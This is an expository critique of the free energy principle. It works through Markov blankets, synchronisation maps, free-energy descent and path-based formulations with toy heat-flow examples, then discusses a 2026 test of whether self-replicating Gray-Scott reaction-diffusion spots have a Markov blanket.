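Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to an early version of the critique by Biehl and colleagues. They agreed that missing influences do not generally produce a blanket, and said that the principle applies only to systems that have both the missing influences and the blanket. They then worked out a general form of flow that has both, in which Q must have no entries linking the internal and active states with the external and sensory ones.

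This condition rules out the thermometer, because of the 4/15 between it and the wall. When the boundary is a single sensory state and the noise is equally strong everywhere, the condition requires the wall to respond to the thermometer exactly as strongly as the thermometer responds to the wall. In a larger system, a sensory state can influence the inside without being influenced in return if the active and internal states circulate around each other.

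In a 2020 paper, Parr, Da Costa and Friston used a stricter condition. Biehl and colleagues showed that this condition turns the system into a chain, in which external states interact with sensory states, sensory with active, and active with internal. Sensory states then can't directly influence internal states, and active states can't directly influence external ones, so Biehl and colleagues doubted that the names "sensory" and "active" still fitted. Friston, Da Costa and Parr regard the chain as a special case, but think it may be common where influences are short-range, as in a simple cell.

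Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, give the exact condition for a system with a normal steady state. Let H be the matrix of curvatures of the surprisal, in which a zero entry means that two states are independent given all the others. If the internal state μ has no influence on the external state η, there is a blanket exactly when

Σ Q(η, i) H(i, μ) = 0, where i runs over every state except η

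With the room, every entry of Q is zero, so the condition holds. With the thermometer, the only remaining term is the 1/15 between courtyard and thermometer multiplied by the thermometer's curvature of 1.86, so the sum has a size of 0.12 and the blanket fails. Heins and Da Costa, who work on the free energy principle, agree with the critics that missing influences do not generally guarantee a blanket.

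### Are blankets rare or common?

How much this matters depends on how many real systems meet the conditions. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examined linear noisy systems with weak couplings, the simplest class that can be out of equilibrium. It considered the pattern of influences, the blanket and the absence of problematic solenoidal couplings as separate requirements. All three held together only in a very narrow range of parameters, and only where perception and action were symmetrical in a way that would be highly unusual for a living thing. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues expected nonlinear systems to be no more likely to meet the requirements, since stronger interactions make it harder to separate inside from outside.

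In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) then tested two nonlinear systems. One was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, each a chaotic set of three equations. The other was an Ising model, a network of units that are each up or down, driven out of equilibrium. Sparse connections did not guarantee a Markov blanket in either system. Ising models further from equilibrium also tended to be further from having a blanket.

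Defenders of the principle answer that these systems are too small. Heins and Da Costa argue that in a large system where most things interact only with their neighbours, most entries of Q and H are zero. The sum in their condition multiplies matching entries from two sparse lists, and if the lists are long enough, their non-zero entries will probably never fall in the same positions. Ramstead and colleagues report that Dalton Sakthivadivel later proved a weakened form of this. He defined a "blanket index" that measures how far a system is from having a strict blanket, and showed that for a broad class of systems the probability of a zero index approaches one as the system grows. Ramstead and colleagues add that most physical systems are very large; a teaspoon of water has about 10²³ molecules.

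The argument is reasonable, but it concerns typical members of a class of systems and depends on interactions being local. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether blankets are rare depends on which systems you assume nature draws from. Eyes and thermometers aren't random draws, because they evolved or were designed to respond to things without disturbing them, and that kind of one-way influence broke the blanket in the building. Ramstead and colleagues write that essentially all physical systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense", but they concede in a footnote that "in some of the more interesting cases" the boundary states are not strictly Markov blankets.

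Da Costa describes the link between sparse influences and blankets as a conjecture with partial proofs. In its support he cites simulations of a "primordial soup" and of sparsely coupled Lorenz systems, so similar equations have provided evidence for both sides. For now it seems safer to test each system than to assume that it has a blanket. A simulated spot that maintains itself offers one such test. (Philosophers also dispute whether a blanket belongs to the system or to somebody's statistical model of it.)

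### The synchronisation map

If there is a blanket, each blanket state has a corresponding average external state and average internal state. The synchronisation map σ takes the average internal state to the average external state for the same blanket state. In general the theory uses the most likely state, or mode, but for a normal distribution this equals the average. In the building, both averages are b/2, so σ leaves the number unchanged. When the room averages 0.8 degrees above its typical temperature, the courtyard also averages 0.8 degrees above its own typical temperature.

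The map doesn't need a blanket. In the thermometer example, the courtyard averages b/2 and the thermometer averages 0.3b, so multiplying the thermometer's average by 5/3 gives the courtyard's. The map does require different blanket states to lead to different average internal states, a condition Ramstead and colleagues state explicitly. If the average internal state were b², for instance, it would be the same for blanket states of 1 and −1, even though the average external states differed. Friston and colleagues also require the internal and active states to each outnumber the sensory states, which limits the straightforward use of their derivation to what they call "large particles" with nontrivial internal dynamics.

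Once there is a map, an observer can attach a belief to each average internal state. When the room averages m, the attached belief about the courtyard is N(m, 1/2), which is the true distribution of the courtyard's temperature at such times. This improves on the river circuit, where an observer could attach a confident or a vague belief to the same voltage, because here the steady state determines the variance. The belief still isn't stored in the room. Friston and colleagues also point out that one can swap the labels and describe the outside as tracking the inside, in which case the courtyard has beliefs about the room.

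The beliefs also belong to the average internal state rather than the system's actual state. Biehl and colleagues noted that in 2013 Friston had attached the beliefs to the internal states themselves. Because the average depends only on the blanket, they found it unclear in what sense the internal states, rather than the blanket, encode the beliefs.

The numbers for the building support their worry. At a given wall temperature, the room's temperature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.71 degrees, while that average varies across wall temperatures with a standard deviation of only 0.5 degrees. Measuring the wall reduces the variance in your estimate of the courtyard's temperature from 0.75 to 0.5, but measuring the room reduces it only to 0.67. Measuring both is no better than measuring the wall alone.

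Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept that the inference appears only on average. They compare this to the way neuroscientists average the brain's responses over many presentations of the same stimulus. The comparison makes sense for describing data, but an animal has to act on its brain's current state rather than on an average.

### Descent on free energy

The last step rewrites the flow of internal and active states as descent on a free energy. In 2013 Friston claimed, in what he called the free energy lemma, that there is always a belief q, fixed by the internal state alone, such that these states descend

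F = surprisal of the blanket and internal states + KL( q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | b) )

where the second term is the divergence of the belief from the posterior.

In the building example, the room's temperature already descends the first term, since that surprisal also has slope 2μ − b in the room's direction. For the temperature to descend the sum at the same rate, the second term must have no slope in that direction. If q has mean m and variance 1/2, the divergence is (m − b/2)², and its slope can be zero for every wall temperature only if m doesn't depend on μ. So the lemma holds for the room only if the "belief" doesn't depend on the room's temperature. A fixed belief that the courtyard is 7 degrees too warm would meet this condition.

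A zero slope does not show that the divergence is at its minimum, because a constant function has zero slope whatever its value. Friston had inferred from the zero slope that the divergence was at its minimum, and therefore that the belief equalled the posterior. Biehl and colleagues proved that the divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the lemma holds. They also constructed systems with active states that have both the pattern of influences and the blanket, but in which no belief satisfies the lemma. Ramstead and colleagues now advise against citing the 2013 paper on this point, and say that newer work has derived the result in another way.

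In the newer versions, the belief belongs to the average internal state and is defined as equal to the posterior. The divergence is then zero, so F equals the surprisal, and anything that descends the surprisal also descends F. This avoids the counterexamples, but Friston, Da Costa and Parr explain that it leaves a choice. One can call the inference exact without being able to say what form the beliefs take, or one can choose a form, such as a normal distribution, in which case the divergence may no longer be constant and the flow only approximates a descent on F. They say the principle is that one can always read the process as an approximation to approximate inference, and that it is "not claiming that self-organisation to steady-state minimises variational free energy".

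In ordinary variational inference, only the divergence changes as the belief improves, but Friston and colleagues stipulate in their derivation that the divergence is zero, so only the surprisal changes. They themselves ask whether calling this variational inference is "just teleological window-dressing".

In the building, the two happen to coincide. If you use the room's actual temperature as the mean of the belief, the divergence is (μ − b/2)², and the surprisal of the room's temperature given the wall is (μ − b/2)² plus a constant. The room's equation, dμ/dt = −2(μ − b/2), is the river circuit's equation running twice as fast, with noise added. But this agreement depends on the constants. If the courtyard loses heat to the sky faster, so that the 2 in its equation becomes 8, the synchronisation map changes and the divergence shrinks to a quarter of its former size, while the room's equation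 stays the same. To still describe the room's flow as a descent on the divergence, the person writing the equations has to multiply the rate of descent by four. As with the governor's constants, no process in the room makes this adjustment.

### The average of a rate and the rate of an average

Even if the flow has the right form, the derivation must still connect it with what the system does over time. Aguilera and colleagues found that the derivation relied on treating two quantities as equal. One is the average rate of change of a state, taken over all the moments when the blanket has a particular value. The other is the rate at which the average state changes as the blanket changes.

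These differ in the building. Across all the moments when the wall is one degree above its typical temperature, the courtyard averages 0.5 degrees above its own, so the courtyard's average rate of change is −2 × 0.5 + 1 = 0. But the wall's temperature is changing at an average rate of 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1 degree an hour, so the courtyard's average for a given wall temperature, b/2, is falling by half a degree an hour. The same figures apply to the room.

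The average room temperature is always at the minimum of the free energy F already. It changes because the wall shifts that minimum, and the gradient of F contributes nothing to the change. Aguilera and colleagues concluded that in linear systems the free energy gradients give no information about how a particular system will behave. They compared the claim to saying that a population's actions maximise fitness on average, which may be true but is of little use for predicting what one animal will do next.

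Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some minimal notes on notation and minima*, accept the mathematics. They trace the confusion to unfortunate notation in the 2020 paper by Parr, Da Costa and Friston, and deny that the principle needs the two quantities to be equal. They also object to the expectation that free energy gradients over internal states should describe the flow of external states. Two flows can be linearly related and share a resting point without looking alike. For example, if arrows all point at the origin, turning each one by 90 degrees produces a flow that circles the origin and never reaches it.

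This answers the charge of error by weakening the principle. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel write that the principle does not establish whether systems really minimise free energy gradients or "whether we can merely describe them as such". That leaves the availability claim, that systems can be described this way, and a prediction claim would need more.

Ramstead and colleagues answer differently, by distinguishing mode matching, where the most likely external state has no dynamics of its own, from mode tracking, where it moves and the internal state follows it. They put the linear systems of Aguilera and colleagues in the first group, and say that the principle applies to these systems but reveals nothing interesting about them. They may be right, but their answer means that defenders of the principle expect the least from the systems in which each step is easiest to check.

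### Paths in place of states

The most recent formulation, developed in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), no longer assumes that the system has a steady state. It uses the probability of a whole path, meaning the system's complete course over some period, instead of the probability of a state. Da Costa now considers a blanket over paths the proper way to define the boundary of a thing.

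A path is improbable to the extent that it departs from the regular flow, because only noise can make it depart. With the noise in the building, and leaving out terms that don't affect the argument, the surprisal of a path is

¼ ∫ [ (dη/dt − f_η)² + (db/dt − f_b)² + (dμ/dt − f_μ)² ] dt

where each f is the regular part of the corresponding equation. If no part of this sum involves both η and μ, then the courtyard's path and the thermometer's path are independent, given the wall's path and the starting temperatures.

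With the thermometer in place, no term combines η and μ, because the wall's flow is η − 2b and the thermometer appears only in its own equation. The thermometer therefore has a blanket over paths, although it had none over states. With the room in place, the wall's flow is η − 2b + μ, and squaring it produces a product of η and μ, so the room has no blanket over paths, although it had a perfect one over states. Anyone who knows the wall's whole history can roughly work out the sum of the courtyard's and the room's temperatures, so if the room was warm, the courtyard was probably cool.

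Da Costa says that a system with a blanket over paths often has a blanket over states too, but the thermometer is a small system that has only the first. The path definition seems better for a theory of inference because it covers one-way sensors and allows internal states to carry memory, since they can depend on the boundary's whole history.

This version meets several objections. It needs no steady state, so it can apply to organisms that grow and age. The pattern of influences now guarantees the blanket, which closes the gap that Biehl and colleagues found between the two definitions. The argument doesn't use the solenoidal couplings, so the narrow range that Aguilera and colleagues found no longer matters. But the path version also delivers less. Ramstead and colleagues call it "more minimalistic" because it leaves open the specific form of the flow that the internal and active states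 follow.

It doesn't change the way the belief gets its content either. Given the wall's history, the thermometer's most likely path is the one without noise, dμ/dt = b − 2μ. Somebody who wanted the best running estimate m of the courtyard's temperature from the same history would use a Kalman filter, the standard method for linear systems with normal noise. After it settles down, the filter for this problem is

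dm/dt = b − 2m + 0.24 (db/dt + 2b − m)

The first part predicts how the courtyard will change. The part in brackets compares the wall's actual behaviour with what the estimate implied, and corrects the estimate accordingly. The thermometer's equation is identical to the prediction part but has no correction. A noise-free thermometer path still reveals the wall's history, which determines the posterior. An observer could therefore attach the correct posterior to each such path, but the observer would then be doing the filtering.

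Friston and colleagues try to establish more than "as if" inference here. They replace white noise with smooth fluctuations, which they consider more realistic in biology, where other dynamical systems usually produce the noise. One can then describe a state by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on, and over a short interval this list determines the path. In these coordinates they write the motion towards the most likely path as a prediction plus an update, the same form as a Bayesian filter, and they argue that the most likely internal and active paths are those of such a filter. For nonlinear systems the argument is an approximation that is good only over short times, and it doesn't cover the white noise in the building. Where it holds, it would connect the dynamics to inference more closely than anything in the steady-state version does. But the filter's generative model still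 comes from the equations of the whole system, so somebody has to know those equations before using the filter to predict anything.

With both kinds of blanket, the observer must also choose which variables make up the boundary, and a system with many parts has an enormous number of candidates. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches for boundaries in data and lets them move, as the boundary of a travelling wave does. The algorithm explains the behaviour of many small components through a few hidden large-scale variables. It labels each component as internal, external or part of the blanket, and does not allow a component to change directly from internal to external. To make the search manageable, it assumes that the large-scale variables have a blanket structure. It can therefore propose a boundary, but a separate test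 is needed to show whether the inside and the outside are independent given that boundary.

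## Do self-maintaining patterns have the boundary the principle requires?

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (2026), Pearson ran such a test on simulated chemical spots that grow, divide and die. The spots seem a fair choice. Friston argued in *Life as we know it* (2013) that a blanket is almost inevitable wherever the parts of a system influence only their neighbours. He compared his own simulations with work on reaction-diffusion systems, in which chemicals react while spreading through a medium, and the spots form in such a system. But he also said that a candle flame can't have a blanket, because gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of molecules almost at once. The spots fall between a cell and a flame, since they keep their shape for a long time but have no membrane, and chemicals flow through them constantly.

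### How the spots live and die

The Gray-Scott model has two chemicals, U and V, on a flat surface. When one unit of U meets two of V, the U turns into a third V. V also decays into an inert product, and a steady feed supplies fresh U. If u and v are the concentrations, then

∂u/∂t = D_u ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = D_v ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The ∇² terms spread each chemical out from where it is concentrated, with U spreading twice as fast as V. The uv² terms represent the reaction, F is the feed rate and k is the decay rate.

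A spot is a patch with a lot of V and little U, and it lasts only as long as enough U diffuses in from around it. In *Complex Patterns in a Simple System*, a 1993 paper on the model, Pearson explained that a growing spot eventually gets so large that its centre can no longer sustain itself and collapses, leaving two spots. Where too many spots crowd together, they all collapse and leave a hole, which spots from its edge soon fill. Lee, McCormick and colleagues (1994) reported the same kind of division in a real experiment in *Experimental observation of self-replicating spots in a reaction-diffusion system*.

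For the 2026 test, Pearson simulated the model on a 1024 by 1024 pixel grid, with F = 0.018 and k = 0.055. At these settings the spots keep dividing and dying and never settle into a fixed pattern. The equations contain no noise, but they are chaotic, so two almost identical copies of the surface eventually differ as much as two unrelated snapshots.

### Where a spot ends

The equations don't define spots, so somebody has to decide where each one begins and ends. Pearson's program first separates pixels with high v from the background and finds the peaks of v, which must be at least 24 pixels apart. It then treats the picture as an upside-down landscape in which each spot is a bowl. As imaginary water fills all the bowls at the same rate, the program draws a border wherever water from two bowls meets. Finally, it joins pieces that are probably one spot because they overlap so much. A typical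 spot has a radius of about 21 pixels.

The interior state is the average v in the spot's core, and the exterior state is the average v in a ring 24 pixels wide just outside its edge. Pearson used two numbers for the boundary, the net flux of U and the net flux of V across the edge. Five hundred snapshots from one long run gave 96,315 observations, each of one spot in one snapshot.

The spots do reasonably well on two preliminary requirements. A boundary should change slowly, and a typical spot moves only about 3% of its radius in the time the empty background takes to recover from a disturbance, although the fluxes change more slowly only than the interior, not the exterior. A boundary should also have separate channels in and out, and in every observation U flowed in and V flowed out. Pearson gives the second result little weight because a patch defined by high v is almost bound to lose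 V and gain U.

### Why knowing the flux makes things worse

The main test measures how much you can learn about the exterior from the interior once you know the boundary. Pearson used conditional mutual information, which is zero only if the interior and exterior are independent given the boundary. It detects relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. The last column below converts each result into the correlation at which two normally distributed variables would be equally dependent.

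| What you already know | Dependence (nats) | Equivalent correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.075 | 0.37 |
| Flux of U and V across the edge | 0.130 | 0.48 |
| Concentrations of U and V at the edge | 0.061 | 0.34 |

A perfect blanket would reduce the dependence to zero. The thermometer on the courtyard wall also lacked a blanket, but its remaining dependence was only about 0.002 nats. Knowing the flux across a spot's edge increases the dependence by 73%, and the dependence rose in all 20 random subsamples that Pearson drew.

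The result looks more favorable with ordinary correlation, because adjusting for flux weakens the correlation between interior and exterior from −0.24 to −0.19. But a correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.075 nats of mutual information, so it misses most of the relationship.

The increase occurs because the interior and the exterior both affect the flux. Statisticians call such a variable a collider, and fixing its value tends to make its causes statistically dependent. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* gives an everyday example. Suppose ear infections and throat infections occur independently in the population. Among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, someone without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because they must have had some other reason to come.

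Diffusion works similarly, because the flux across an edge depends on the difference in concentration between its two sides. If you know the difference, you can calculate the concentration on one side from the concentration on the other.

The building from the previous section shows how misleading this can be. With the room in place, the wall's temperature b was a perfect blanket between the courtyard and the room. Suppose you instead measure the heat flowing from the wall into the room, which is proportional to b − μ. Knowing this flow raises the correlation between courtyard and room from 1/3 to 1/2, because at a given rate of flow, a warmer room means a warmer wall, which suggests a warmer courtyard.

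So a system can have a perfect blanket and still fail a test that uses flux. The 73% increase is therefore weak evidence against the free energy principle, even though it is Pearson's main result. The concentrations at the edge are a fairer choice, since they correspond to the wall's temperature. Using them reduces the dependence by only about a fifth, which is more damaging to the principle. Pearson still kept flux as the main boundary variable, because switching to whatever works best would invite the accusation of fitting a boundary after the fact, which critics call the "Markov blanket trick".

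The dependence remains after adjustments for crowding and spot size, and when Pearson compares each spot only with itself at other times. A simpler way of picking out spots, with a fixed cutoff for v, gives a similar rise, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. For pairs of touching spots that this method had to split, however, the dependence is small and flux removes more than half of it.

### A band around the spot

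Pearson then asked how much of the surroundings must be known before the interior gives no further information about what lies beyond them. The new boundary was the flux plus the average concentrations in a band around the spot. The new exterior was a ring just outside that band, so the band and ring never overlapped. Pearson repeated the measurement on control disks of the same size, placed where there was no spot.

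| Dependence (nats) | No band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

(The values below zero are estimation error. The figure for spots without a band differs from the earlier 0.130 because the exterior ring is slightly different.)

A band 24 pixels wide, a little more than one spot radius, screens off the interior. Friston's argument from short-range influence predicts this kind of result. But it's a strange boundary for an organism, since a band that wide covers more than three times the area of the spot inside it.

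The empty disks are a bigger problem because they are screened off too, and by a thinner band. The screening therefore comes from how chemicals spread through the medium and doesn't require a spot. The only difference is that a spot's influence reaches about 8 pixels further. If a blanket were enough for inference, an arbitrary patch of the surface between the spots would be inferring the state of its surroundings.

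### A free energy for the spots

Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for each spot. The exterior is the hidden state and the two fluxes are the observation. The prior is a normal distribution fitted to the exterior values of all the spots, and the likelihood comes from a regression of flux on exterior. The belief comes from a second regression, which predicts the exterior from the interior. This follows Friston's idea that internal states stand for beliefs about external ones.

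The median divergence between this belief and the exact posterior is only 0.01 nats. The free energy is therefore almost entirely the surprisal of the flux, which measures how unusual a spot's flux is compared with that of other spots.

Pearson aligned 689 divisions and averaged their free-energy curves. Free energy rises as a spot approaches division, drops when it divides, and rises again in the daughter spots. Pearson had originally hoped to find this pattern, which could easily be presented as a sign that the spots regulate themselves.

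However, a much simpler calculation gives nearly the same curve. Pearson took the average profile of v from the centre of a spot outwards, and measured how far each spot's profile departs from it. This needs no prior, likelihood or belief. The departure roughly doubles before division, falls by more than a factor of three at division, and has a correlation of 0.93 with the averaged free energy. Across individual observations the correlation is 0.86, and about a third of the variance the two measures share comes from the size of the spots.

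The two Gray-Scott equations specify how the concentrations at each point on the surface change, given the concentrations there and nearby. They contain no term for the average v in a core or for the flux across an outline that Pearson's program drew, and nothing in them computes the free energy. The simulation would run exactly the same if nobody had fitted the regressions.

Pearson explains that the fit isn't evidence of inference because a fit counts only if it could have failed had the hypothesis been false. If the spots inferred nothing, the regressions would still have produced coefficients, and the coefficients would still have given a free energy. Since the free energy is mostly the surprisal of the flux, it would still have changed whenever a spot's flux became unusual, as it does when the spot divides. Fitting the model to half of the data and checking it on the other half gives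 a correlation of 1.000000, but this shows only that the two halves have the same statistics.

Screening, by contrast, is a test that the spots could fail, and they did fail it with the boundaries at their edges. Pearson's further claim that screening is what would count as evidence seems too generous, because the empty disks pass with a thick enough band. Screening is only one of the conditions for the inferential reading, so passing would not have shown that the spots infer anything.

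### What a defender can answer

Pearson doesn't claim that the spots have no blanket at all, and defenders of the principle have several replies to the test. But they can't easily say that the system is too small, as they did about the earlier tests. The coupled Lorenz systems and Ising models that Aguilera and colleagues examined had six variables each, whereas Pearson's grid has about two million, which interact only over short distances. Heins and Da Costa had called for checks on realistic models of locally interacting systems. Pearson's grid is a reasonable candidate, though the test covers only one model at one setting of F and k.

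A better reply is that Pearson's boundary is too crude. Averaging the interior and exterior separately can't create a dependence between them, because it only discards information. Averaging the boundary can, because the discarded detail may be needed to screen the interior from the exterior. A spot's edge is roughly 130 pixels long, with two concentrations at every pixel, and Pearson reduced these to two numbers. Knowing every concentration along the edge might screen the interior much better, but nobody has tested that. There is some reason to doubt that the screening would be complete. In the 1993 paper, Pearson estimated that a molecule takes about as long to diffuse across a spot as the spot takes to reproduce. The interior should therefore retain traces of past conditions at the edge, and the thermometer's blanket failed because of traces like these.

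Defenders might also settle for approximate screening. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, requires a blanket only for the variables one wants to measure. Pearson thinks too much dependence remains after conditioning on the edge for the edge to count as even a weak blanket. The thick band would qualify, but so would the band around an empty disk.

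The principle also assumes random noise, which the Gray-Scott equations lack. But Aguilera and colleagues point out that a chaotic system has a rich steady-state distribution even without noise, so one can still ask whether the inside and outside are independent. A noisy version of the spots might give different numbers.

The most important reply is that Pearson tested single instants, whereas Friston and colleagues now define a thing by a blanket over paths, given the starting state. The spots satisfy this definition, but so does any closed outline on the surface, including one around an empty disk. Without noise, the starting state and the history of the outline completely determine what happens inside, so learning about the outside adds no information.

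*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* accepts a similar point, that in a medium whose parts interact only with their neighbours, every small element has a blanket simply because of how the parts are connected. The paper therefore adds a requirement that the chosen blankets give the simplest account of the whole system's large-scale behaviour. Because the boundaries can move, even a flame can have one, and the paper's algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a simulated burning fuse. The algorithm might well pick out Pearson's spots and ignore the empty disks, but it would do so because the spots make the surface easier to describe, which they could do without inferring anything.

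## Does the free energy description explain anything that the dynamics do not?

Suppose that a system passes every test so far. It has a steady state and a blanket, and each step of the derivation holds for it. The building with the courtyard, the wall and the room comes close to this ideal, and anyone who wants to know what the room will do already has an equation:

dμ/dt = b − 2μ + noise

Here μ is again the temperature of the room and b that of the wall, both in degrees above their typical values. This equation is already complete, so a free energy description can't supply anything missing from it. If the description is worth having, it must be for some other reason.

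### The same path under another name

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, start by treating the motion of the internal states as a descent on the surprisal of the internal and blanket states together. For the building, this surprisal is

μ² − bμ + ¾b² + constant

As before, gradient descent on the surprisal gives the room's flow, b − 2μ. They then replace the surprisal with the free energy F, which is the surprisal plus the divergence of the observer's belief from the posterior.

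This substitution does not change the equation only because Ramstead and colleagues stipulate that the divergence is zero. They describe the extra term as "inflationary" and the substitution as "seemingly vacuous", though they think it allows interesting interpretations.

The stipulation matters. If the wall is held at one degree above its typical temperature and the room starts at zero, the room's equation without noise gives a temperature of 0.43 degrees after an hour, on its way to 0.5. If the mean of the belief is now taken to be the room's actual temperature, the divergence is (μ − b/2)² again and doesn't vanish. It has the same slope as the surprisal, so F is twice as steep as the surprisal alone. A room that descended this F would reach 0.49 degrees after an hour, but a good thermometer would show 0.43. Adding a term with a slope therefore gives the equation of a different room, unless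 the rate of descent is halved to compensate, while adding a term with no slope leaves every path unchanged, including the noisy ones.

So someone who knows the equations gains no new prediction about the room from the free energy description. The description could still be useful. Physicists often rewrite equations without changing their solutions, because the new form makes some question easier to answer.

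### A guarantee of stability

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that depends on a system's state and never rises while the system runs without noise. The energy of a marble rolling around a bowl is an example, because friction keeps reducing it. So you can tell without calculating the marble's path that it will end up at the bottom.

Ramstead and colleagues propose surprisal, or free energy, as a Lyapunov function for any system that the principle covers. For the surprisal ℑ of all the states together, this is easy to check. When Q is constant, the rate of change of ℑ along a noise-free path is

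dℑ/dt = ∇ℑ · (−Γ∇ℑ + Q∇ℑ) = −∇ℑ · Γ∇ℑ

The solenoidal flow runs along lines of equal surprisal, so it leaves surprisal unchanged, and the rest of the flow never increases it. One line of algebra therefore shows that the building will return to its typical temperatures after any disturbance, and the same algebra works for a system with a thousand variables.

But ℑ comes from the steady state, so one has to know that the system settles down before one can write ℑ. An engineer normally finds a Lyapunov function from the equations and uses it to learn whether the machine is stable. In Ramstead and colleagues' account, an object is stable because it persists, and they acknowledge that this inverts the usual reasoning.

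Watt's governor shows what gets lost. Its two equations, simplified for small departures from the steady state, imply that the engine settles only if

b/m > 2G/(I ω₀)

where b is now the friction constant of the governor's arms, m the mass in the same friction term, G the load, I the flywheel's inertia and ω₀ the steady speed. With less friction than this, the speed swings up and down by more and more. So fitting a lighter flywheel can ruin a governor that used to work, which is a useful thing to know before fitting one. The active inference reading of the governor by Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg contains no such condition. Its agent expects the arms to return to θ₀ whether or not there is enough friction for them to do so. A defender could answer that the principle doesn't apply to an engine that never settles. That's true, but then somebody has to establish that the engine settles before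 applying the principle.

The guarantee also weakens when the system is considered without its surroundings. Suppose the courtyard is two degrees too warm while the wall and the room are at their typical temperatures, so the free energy of the wall and room is at its minimum. Heat then comes through the wall and, without any noise, the free energy rises to about 0.09 nats above its minimum after half an hour before falling again. If the wall's temperature stayed fixed, changes in the room's temperature could only lower the free energy, but surroundings rarely keep the wall's temperature fixed.

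### Hidden insides

Ramstead and colleagues also consider cases where the equations are unavailable because an observer can see only the boundary of a thing. The observer looks for the generative model that best accounts for what happens at the boundary, then uses it to describe the inside. They expect this to be more tractable than studying how the inside and the outside drive each other, which may be highly nonlinear.

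The best case that the free energy description explains something the dynamics do not is Bogacz's example of an animal that judges the size of its food from reflected light. A biologist who can't see into the animal's head could watch which pieces it picks up in daylight and estimate what size it expects and how far it trusts its eyes. Those few numbers are enough to predict which pieces it will pick up at dusk. Nobody could make that prediction from a list of the animal's neurons without knowing how they are connected.

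This is a real advantage, but it comes from guessing a simple model. The building needs no guessing, and there free energy is harder to use than the dynamics. Writing down F requires the joint distribution of the temperatures, which depends on how quickly the courtyard loses heat to the sky. The room's own equation fits on one line and doesn't include that rate.

Different internal dynamics can also produce the same behaviour at the boundary, so observing the boundary isn't always enough to tell them apart. Ramstead and colleagues write that the right generative model gives a "complete (but not over-complete)" description of the internal dynamics, even though nobody can observe them. But suppose there are two rooms behind the wall instead of one. Each obeys the old room's equation, each has half the old room's effect on the wall, and the draughts in each have twice the variance. The average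 of their temperatures then behaves exactly as the single room's temperature did, and so does the wall. No recording of the wall, however long, would show how many rooms there are. Opening a door would, and neuroscientists can similarly use electrodes to measure activity inside the brain.

Ramstead and colleagues partly concede this when they write that "we can in principle tell any story that we like" about internal states, provided the observable evidence supports it. In the two-room building, the evidence supports both stories equally well.

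### One principle for many systems

Colombo and Wright (2018) write in *First principles in the life sciences* that Friston proposed the free energy principle to account for perception, learning and action, and that people have since applied it to evolution, development and the anatomy of the brain. People have variously called it a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative.

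Describing so many systems with one formalism could be valuable in itself. A technique that works for modelling cells might also work for brains. Some philosophers add that the free energy principle unifies more than Bayes' rule does, because its applications draw on findings from psychology and neuroscience, so researchers can use the theory and the findings to correct each other.

How useful this is depends on what the systems share. Newton's law of gravitation unified the tides with the orbits of the planets, and the gravitational constant is the same in both, so measuring it in one improves predictions about the other. The free energy principle has no such constant shared across systems. Someone who has worked out the building's generative model knows the format of a bacterium's model but nothing about its contents.

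Critics also argue that the principle achieves its generality by leaving out biology. Friston and his collaborators imagined a snowflake with wings, which could fly to colder air instead of drifting until it melted. Such a snowflake might stay in existence by keeping its temperature steady, which biologists call homeostasis, or by keeping its structure intact when disturbed, which they call robustness. In real organisms these have different causes. For example, sweating cools a runner, and clotting closes a cut. A description that counts both as staying in typical states applies to both, but a doctor needs to know which has failed and why.

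Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) object to another feature that the principle takes from physics, a predefined phase space, which lists in advance every state a system could be in. Such a list is reasonable for a gas in a box, but evolution produces kinds of organisation that nobody could have put on it beforehand.

General models can still explain things. In the 1990s the biologist Stuart Kauffman simulated highly idealised networks of molecules to find out whether order could appear in them without natural selection. It could, and the missing chemical detail hardly mattered, because the question was general and the answer could have been no. Whether a thing at steady state tends towards its more probable states is also a general question, but its answer follows from the definitions. Gomez-Marin worries in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer* that, "seeking to understand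 everything in principle, we may explain nothing in practice."

### Functions and mechanisms

Many philosophers of science think that explaining a biological phenomenon means describing its mechanism: the parts responsible for it, what each part does and how they fit together. By this standard the free energy principle looks like a weak explanation, because it specifies what a brain should achieve without naming any part that achieves it. It might still help researchers look for those parts.

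One reply is that the names of parts don't explain much. If anatomists had called the heart's atria As and its ventricles Bs, we would understand the heart just as well. Knowing each chamber's role does help, and a theory of roles is a functional theory.

The reply is right about names. But a description of the heart's role that is detailed enough for a cardiologist includes four chambers, their valves and the order in which the chambers contract. From these we can predict that a leaking valve will let blood flow backwards. "The heart keeps the blood moving" also describes the heart's function, but we can't predict anything about valves from it. "The brain minimises free energy" is much closer to this general description.

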